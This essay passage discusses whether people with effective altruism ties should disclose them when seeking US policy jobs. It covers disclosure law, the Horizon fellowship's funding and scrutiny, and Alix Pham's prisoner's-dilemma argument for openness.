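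Matt thinks part of the problem is that people answer using a private definition. They tell themselves that EAs are hardcore utilitarians who want power, conclude that they aren't one, and say so. But the person asking usually means the people who go to the conferences and write on the Forum. In a job interview, a good test is whether the answer is true by the interviewer's definition. If an applicant ran an EA group and answers "no" because she rejects utilitarianism, she knows her answer is false in the sense the interviewer means, even if it is true by her own definition.

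One reader took the Wired answers as a polite way of setting a boundary, meaning roughly "I don't want to talk about EA". That may work at a dinner party, but an employer who asks about a candidate's background wants a factual answer. A candidate who would rather not discuss it can say so. Another reader thought that Anthropic's staff disagree with many EAs about whether anyone should be building such powerful AI. That is a good reason to reject the label, but it doesn't explain claiming to know little about the movement. A third noted that Askell's own website displays her pledge to give away part of her income, which would be odd if she were hiding her ties to EA. Her remark was also about the company, not herself, so the charge against her seems weaker than the one against Amodei.

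Matt also dismissed "I don't do labels" as a non-answer, because people can always say how far a label applies to them. A reader objected that plenty of people who oppose fascism would hesitate to call themselves "antifascist", because the word suggests they belong to activist groups. I think the reader is right that people can have good reason to refuse a label, but I agree with Matt that they should still answer the question. For example, an applicant can decline to be called an EA and still say that she ran an EA group.

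Matt blames the evasions on trauma, arguing that the fall of FTX hurt EAs far out of proportion to their part in it and left them unable to talk normally about their beliefs. A commenter offers a simpler explanation, that more EAs are now close to real power and have tactical reasons not to say what they think. The second explanation is more worrying for someone seeking a job in Congress, because the temptation to hide her views will grow as her career advances.

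### What the law requires

No US law requires an applicant to list everything on a CV. But section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the federal government about something material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The section applies to both spoken and written lies, and covers personnel matters in Congress as well as in the agencies. It also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", though courts have generally treated silence as concealment only when the person had a duty to disclose. Prosecution for lying about a student society seems very unlikely, but an applicant could plausibly lose the job over it.

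Official forms differ from CVs because the government chooses the questions. New federal employees generally sign a Declaration for Federal Employment, which covers matters such as criminal convictions, past firings and unpaid federal debts. They can lose the job over a false answer, even after they've started. Applicants for a security clearance have long filled in Standard Form 86, which requires them to list ten years of jobs, including self-employment. They must also report membership of groups devoted to terrorism or to the violent overthrow of the government, but the form has no general question about charities or social movements.

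The committee applicant could therefore leave her unpaid EA role off a clearance form, unless a question specifically called for it. She would have to list a job at an EA organisation, and her fellowship too if it was employment. Investigators also interview people who know the applicant. If one of them mentions EA and the investigator asks her about it, she has to tell the truth.

Until recently, many civil service applicants also had to write an essay on how they would advance the president's policies, naming one or two executive orders or initiatives that mattered to them. A federal judge blocked the essay question on 11 September 2026 (Bracken, 2026, *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications*). The judge found that the unions challenging it were likely to show the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in asking such applicants about their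 political beliefs. The block lasts until the court orders otherwise, but it concerns civil service vacancies, so it doesn't stop the White House from asking candidates for political appointments about their loyalties.

Senior officials have to disclose much more. Under the Ethics in Government Act, a new senior official must report outside positions held in the current year and the two calendar years before it. Unpaid seats on nonprofit boards count, except at religious, social, fraternal and political organizations. The official must also name each source that paid them more than $5,000 in either of the two earlier years. Senior congressional staff file similar reports, but junior aides usually don't. A nominee who worked for Coefficient Giving last year would have to list it, and the public could ask to see the form.

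## What the network gives applicants, and what hiding costs others

An applicant who hides a tie may also lose some of the help that came with it. The EA and AI safety communities pay for courses and fellowships, and their members act as referees, make introductions and run organisations that hire. This help matters a lot in Washington, where jobs often depend on personal contacts. 80,000 Hours tells newcomers that 20 to 30 coffee chats isn't unusual for someone entering a new part of the city's policy world, and it offers suitable people connections and sometimes help finding a job or funding. It also recommends a course on AI governance by BlueDot Impact, whose alumni have gone on to work at RAND and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

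An applicant who hides her ties can still use some of the network in private. A friend from her student group can tell her about a vacancy without anyone else knowing. But her best referee may be the person who supervised her grant-funded research, and explaining how they know each other could reveal the tie. If she skips conferences to avoid being photographed, she won't meet people there who might have introduced her to an employer.

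### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon fellowship combines most of these benefits. Its call for 2027 fellows, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Fellows first train part-time for about three months, mostly online. Horizon then spends two months helping them find a host through introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice. Most fellows get several offers, and Horizon pays their salaries.

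A committee that would hesitate to spend one of its few salaries on an engineer with no policy experience can therefore try her out for a year at no cost. When she applies for her next job, she has a year in Congress on her CV and a boss there who can vouch for her. This may be worth more to her than the salary, because she no longer has to rely on referees from EA.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advertisement that it has made more than 80 placements since 2022, with another 35 fellows in 2026. Past hosts include the State Department, the Commerce Department and the military research agency DARPA. Over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, some of them at the Defense Department. That department publicly attacked EA a few weeks after Horizon's call for applications closed.

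These are Horizon's own figures, and they don't show how many alumni would have found such jobs anyway. Horizon picks people who want policy careers and interview well. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation for donors, judged it too early to be confident about the programme's effect on fellows' careers, though the fellows its evaluators interviewed said it had influenced their decision to enter public service. Even so, if money from EA's largest funder shut people out of Washington, far fewer than 90% of alumni would have found jobs there. The 90% figure predates the attacks of September 2026, so it is weak evidence of how alumni will fare now.

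Horizon also helps people who aren't ready for a fellowship or don't want one. It held a workshop in Washington in August 2026 with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised free travel for participants and meetings with AI policy staff in the administration and Congress. A separate programme, described in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), offers money and connections to mid-career people who need 3 to 12 months to move into AI policy.

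Universities pass these notices on to students who may never have heard of EA. The opportunities board on effectivealtruism.org also listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so some applicants come through the movement. A recruiter who assumes every Horizon fellow is an effective altruist will often be wrong, but the fellow may have to correct the mistake herself.

### The record it leaves

Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. According to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, 11 funders gave it $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). The couple are also the main donors to Coefficient Giving. Almost half of the total came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on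 money from other donors, so the filings don't show whether Horizon's donors span the ideological spectrum, as Horizon says they do.

The first major press scrutiny came from Politico in October 2023. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One EA Forum reader took the article to imply that Horizon's fellows might be too sympathetic to the big AI companies, or might care about distant risks at the expense of present ones.

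The next summer Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he described Moskovitz as a leader of the EA movement who was paying for "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. The arrangement relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets nonprofits and universities lend staff to federal agencies. Cruz asked for a list of everyone working at Commerce under that law or a similar programme, with each person's title, office and AI work, and a copy of the agreement that placed them there. *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) shows that three other agencies got similar requests.

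Cruz then began scrutinising outside organisations. In September 2024 he asked RAND to identify all its employees, fellows and consultants who had worked with or for the federal government (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024). Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents, and singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

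The letter to Commerce asks for names but doesn't accuse any fellow of breaking a rule. Still, a junior fellow could have ended up on a list for a Senate committee just by accepting a placement. The letter also shows that critics look at people's online profiles. In its footnotes, Cruz's staff cited Paul Christiano's personal website and another official's LinkedIn page to establish that both had worked for AI companies.

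Cruz didn't oppose technical expertise in government. Founders Pledge cites his remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI as evidence that the country needs programmes like Horizon's. Horizon lists his committee among its past hosts, without specifying whether the fellows worked for the committee's Republicans or its Democrats.

When the Washington Examiner investigated Horizon in 2025, it drew on profiles that Horizon had published to celebrate its fellows. Two profiles mentioned work on export controls, a policy many effective altruists support, and both fellows had received offers to stay in government. The paper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill on chip exports. Banks's office didn't answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the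 bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest.

Horizon's defenders reply that fellows think for themselves. A source close to the institute told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and EA, and that some are sceptical of both. The Washington Examiner acknowledged in its 2026 report on Biden's AI staff that ties to a think tank don't show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. Donors often support people who already agree with them. Ben Buchanan, one of the staff in that report, said he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The government reimbursed Georgetown University for his salary every month, so a donor wasn't paying for his work in the White House.

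This is a good answer to the charge that funders control the people they fund, but it doesn't address Stretton's objection to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. A fellow who came to support export controls on her own would still have that conflict of interest.

Old coverage also leads to new coverage. Cruz cited Politico's article when he wrote that critics had "reasonable concerns" about the fellows, and the Examiner quoted that sentence almost two years later. In September 2026 the Examiner published another investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026), into who backs the organisations that warn about AI. A fellow who appears in such a story can at least point to the same record in her defence, especially if a Republican office supervised her work.

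### Pham's case for openness

Alix Pham, the EA Switzerland organiser whom an employer once turned down partly over her affiliation, argued in August 2024 that hiding such ties also harms other people in the movement.

She acknowledges that people who hide a tie avoid real risks, since if they were open about it, some people wouldn't take them seriously and some employers wouldn't hire them. But if they then do something good, nobody credits EA with it. During a scandal, though, everyone looks for someone to blame and traces the connections of those involved, which people rarely do when the news is good. EA therefore becomes known mainly for its scandals, which makes a tie more damaging to disclose and presumably persuades more people to hide theirs.

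Pham adds that the few members who remain visible come to represent the rest. She borrows this idea from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who found that when an organisation had very few women, male colleagues treated each one as a representative of her gender. A commenter pointed out that this can happen to people who haven't sought attention. The OpenAI directors hadn't been especially vocal about EA, but people singled them out anyway.

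Congressional fellowships fit the claim about credit. If a fellow helps a senator write a good bill, the senator gets the credit, and a reporter is more likely to mention the fellow's funder if the bill is controversial. FTX fits less well, because Bankman-Fried was famous for his links to EA and his fraud would have damaged the movement however many others had been open about theirs. Still, more visible members might have made him seem less typical.

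### A prisoner's dilemma, with invented numbers

Pham calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by hiding their ties whatever the others do, but if everyone hides them, all end up worse off than if everyone had been open.

Suppose 100 people with EA ties want policy jobs, and being open about those ties means a person gets half a job offer fewer, on average, over the next five years. Her openness also improves EA's reputation slightly, which brings each of the 100, including her, an extra 0.02 of an offer. She ends up 0.48 of an offer worse off, but the better reputation brings the group 2 extra offers in total, or 1.5 after subtracting the half she loses.

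| How many are open | Change in offers for each open person | Change in offers for each hidden person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −0.48 | +0.02 |
| 99 | +1.48 | +1.98 |
| All 100 | +1.50 | – |

A person gets 0.48 more offers by hiding, whatever the others do. If all 100 hide for this reason, nobody gains anything, although each would have had 1.5 more offers if everyone had been open. If more than 25 are open, even those who are open get more offers than if everybody had hidden. This fits Pham's hope that openness could become normal after enough people chose it.

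The dilemma also depends on people caring mostly about their own careers. Someone who valued other members' job offers as much as her own would choose to be open, since 2 is more than 0.5. One commenter thought this made the argument especially useful for effective altruists, who might accept a personal loss once they noticed the benefit to others. But they would need some reason to believe the benefit is that large.

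### When the argument fails

The example unrealistically assumes that everyone would lose the same number of offers by being open. Suppose ten of the 100 want political appointments in an administration that has denounced EA, and each would lose three offers by being open. If each one's openness brings the group only two offers, the group does better when those ten hide their ties and the other 90 are open. Pham herself allowed for exceptional cases. She also said she could put honesty about her affiliation above a job partly because her finances weren't precarious.

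Openness may also do less for EA's reputation than Pham expects. If each open person brought each of the others only 0.004 of an offer, the group would gain 0.4 of an offer for every 0.5 it gave up. Openness might even harm EA's reputation, because hostile readers can take visible EAs in government as proof of a plot. Horizon published its fellows' achievements, and the Examiner used them as evidence of Horizon's influence.

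Nobody has measured this effect. One commenter, disillusioned with the community, suspected that scandals had damaged EA's name beyond repair and guessed that about 90% of news articles mentioning EA were negative. The commenter wanted data before making a sacrifice that might be useless. Pham replied that they probably disagreed about whether a more diverse set of visible members would help. She still wanted people to choose deliberately, since many seemed to hide their ties only because it was the default.

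Even if openness helps the movement, its ideas might spread faster without its name. A commenter who usually avoids the label argued that EA will have succeeded when its values are common and it is no longer a movement. The commenter thought many people would accept an argument about cost-effectiveness from a neutral source but reject it from EA. Pham didn't see this as a real disagreement, because she was asking people to acknowledge an affiliation, for example with a community that inspires them, rather than adopt an identity. She thought EA would feel less like a closed group if more people acknowledged their ties to it.

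Another commenter applied the point to politicians, saying they could put EA's good ideas into practice without giving the movement anything back, if that was the best way to get them done, but should still avoid deceiving anyone about their links. Pham called this a useful framing, but it's a serious problem for her argument. A senator's aide who improves a law on AI safety may do far more good that way than by improving EA's reputation.

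### Who should pay for the reputation

The commenter with the strongest objections asked why ordinary members should sacrifice their careers over damage that leaders had done. The commenter gave the example of a hypothetical Jane, who doesn't want to be publicly linked to EA because of what certain prominent EAs did. The commenter argued that her reluctance and their conduct both contribute to the problem, but that nobody should assume by default that Jane is the one who has to change. Pham agreed this was fair.

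Pham had also described people who benefit from EA without openly supporting it as free riders. The same commenter found it hard to apply the term to someone who donates 10% of their income or works for far less than they could earn elsewhere. The commenter was also unsure whether a grant from Open Philanthropy counted as a benefit from EA, because the funder didn't seem to consider itself accountable to the community. Pham said she would think about it. The term seems wrong for most of these people, even if they add to the problem she describes.

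The commenter also noted that political parties and religions have names for their factions, so a member can support the party while rejecting one of its wings. EA has no equally effective names for its factions, so a development economist and someone who fears AI catastrophe share a label. Another reader said that people had discouraged them from correcting false claims about EA, and that going public was hard when such claims went unanswered. Pham agreed that the community had communicated too little when it was in the news and said she had told the Centre for Effective Altruism so. Better public explanations would make it easier for everyone to be open about their ties, and Jane would not have to be open first.

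### When openness pays for itself

Some people may face no dilemma, if openness earns them enough trust to outweigh its disadvantages. Pham's evidence is an AI governance organisation whose contacts asked it to explain the OpenAI board fight. Its leaders told her that people outside EA easily distinguished them from Altman and Bankman-Fried. Being open took some extra work, but they didn't regard it as a sacrifice. However, an organisation that lost its contacts' trust might have closed or gone quiet, so Pham would be less likely to hear from it.

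A pseudonymous quick take on the Forum describes how its author became more open about EA. As a civil servant, they mentioned EA only in trusted settings, avoided permanent records of it and sometimes deliberately distanced themselves from it. They later joined an organisation with EA ties and decided to be more open, particularly about effective giving. They argued that ideas need visible examples to become social norms, and said that most people they met either hadn't heard of EA or felt neutral to positive about it once the author explained it. They listed longtermism, elitism and FTX among EA's reputational problems but didn't mention the Trump administration, so they almost certainly wrote before September 2026.

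A reader suggested the phrase "moderately EA", but the author decided it wouldn't be accurate, because they care about shrimp welfare and think people hugely underrate existential risk. They preferred to say that they were in the movement but didn't endorse everything done in its name.

Their caution may have served them well in the civil service, and they didn't say they regretted it. By the time they changed their mind, their employer's links to EA were already somewhat public, so hiding protected them less and being open added less risk. They were still taking some risk, because they had thought about running for office one day.
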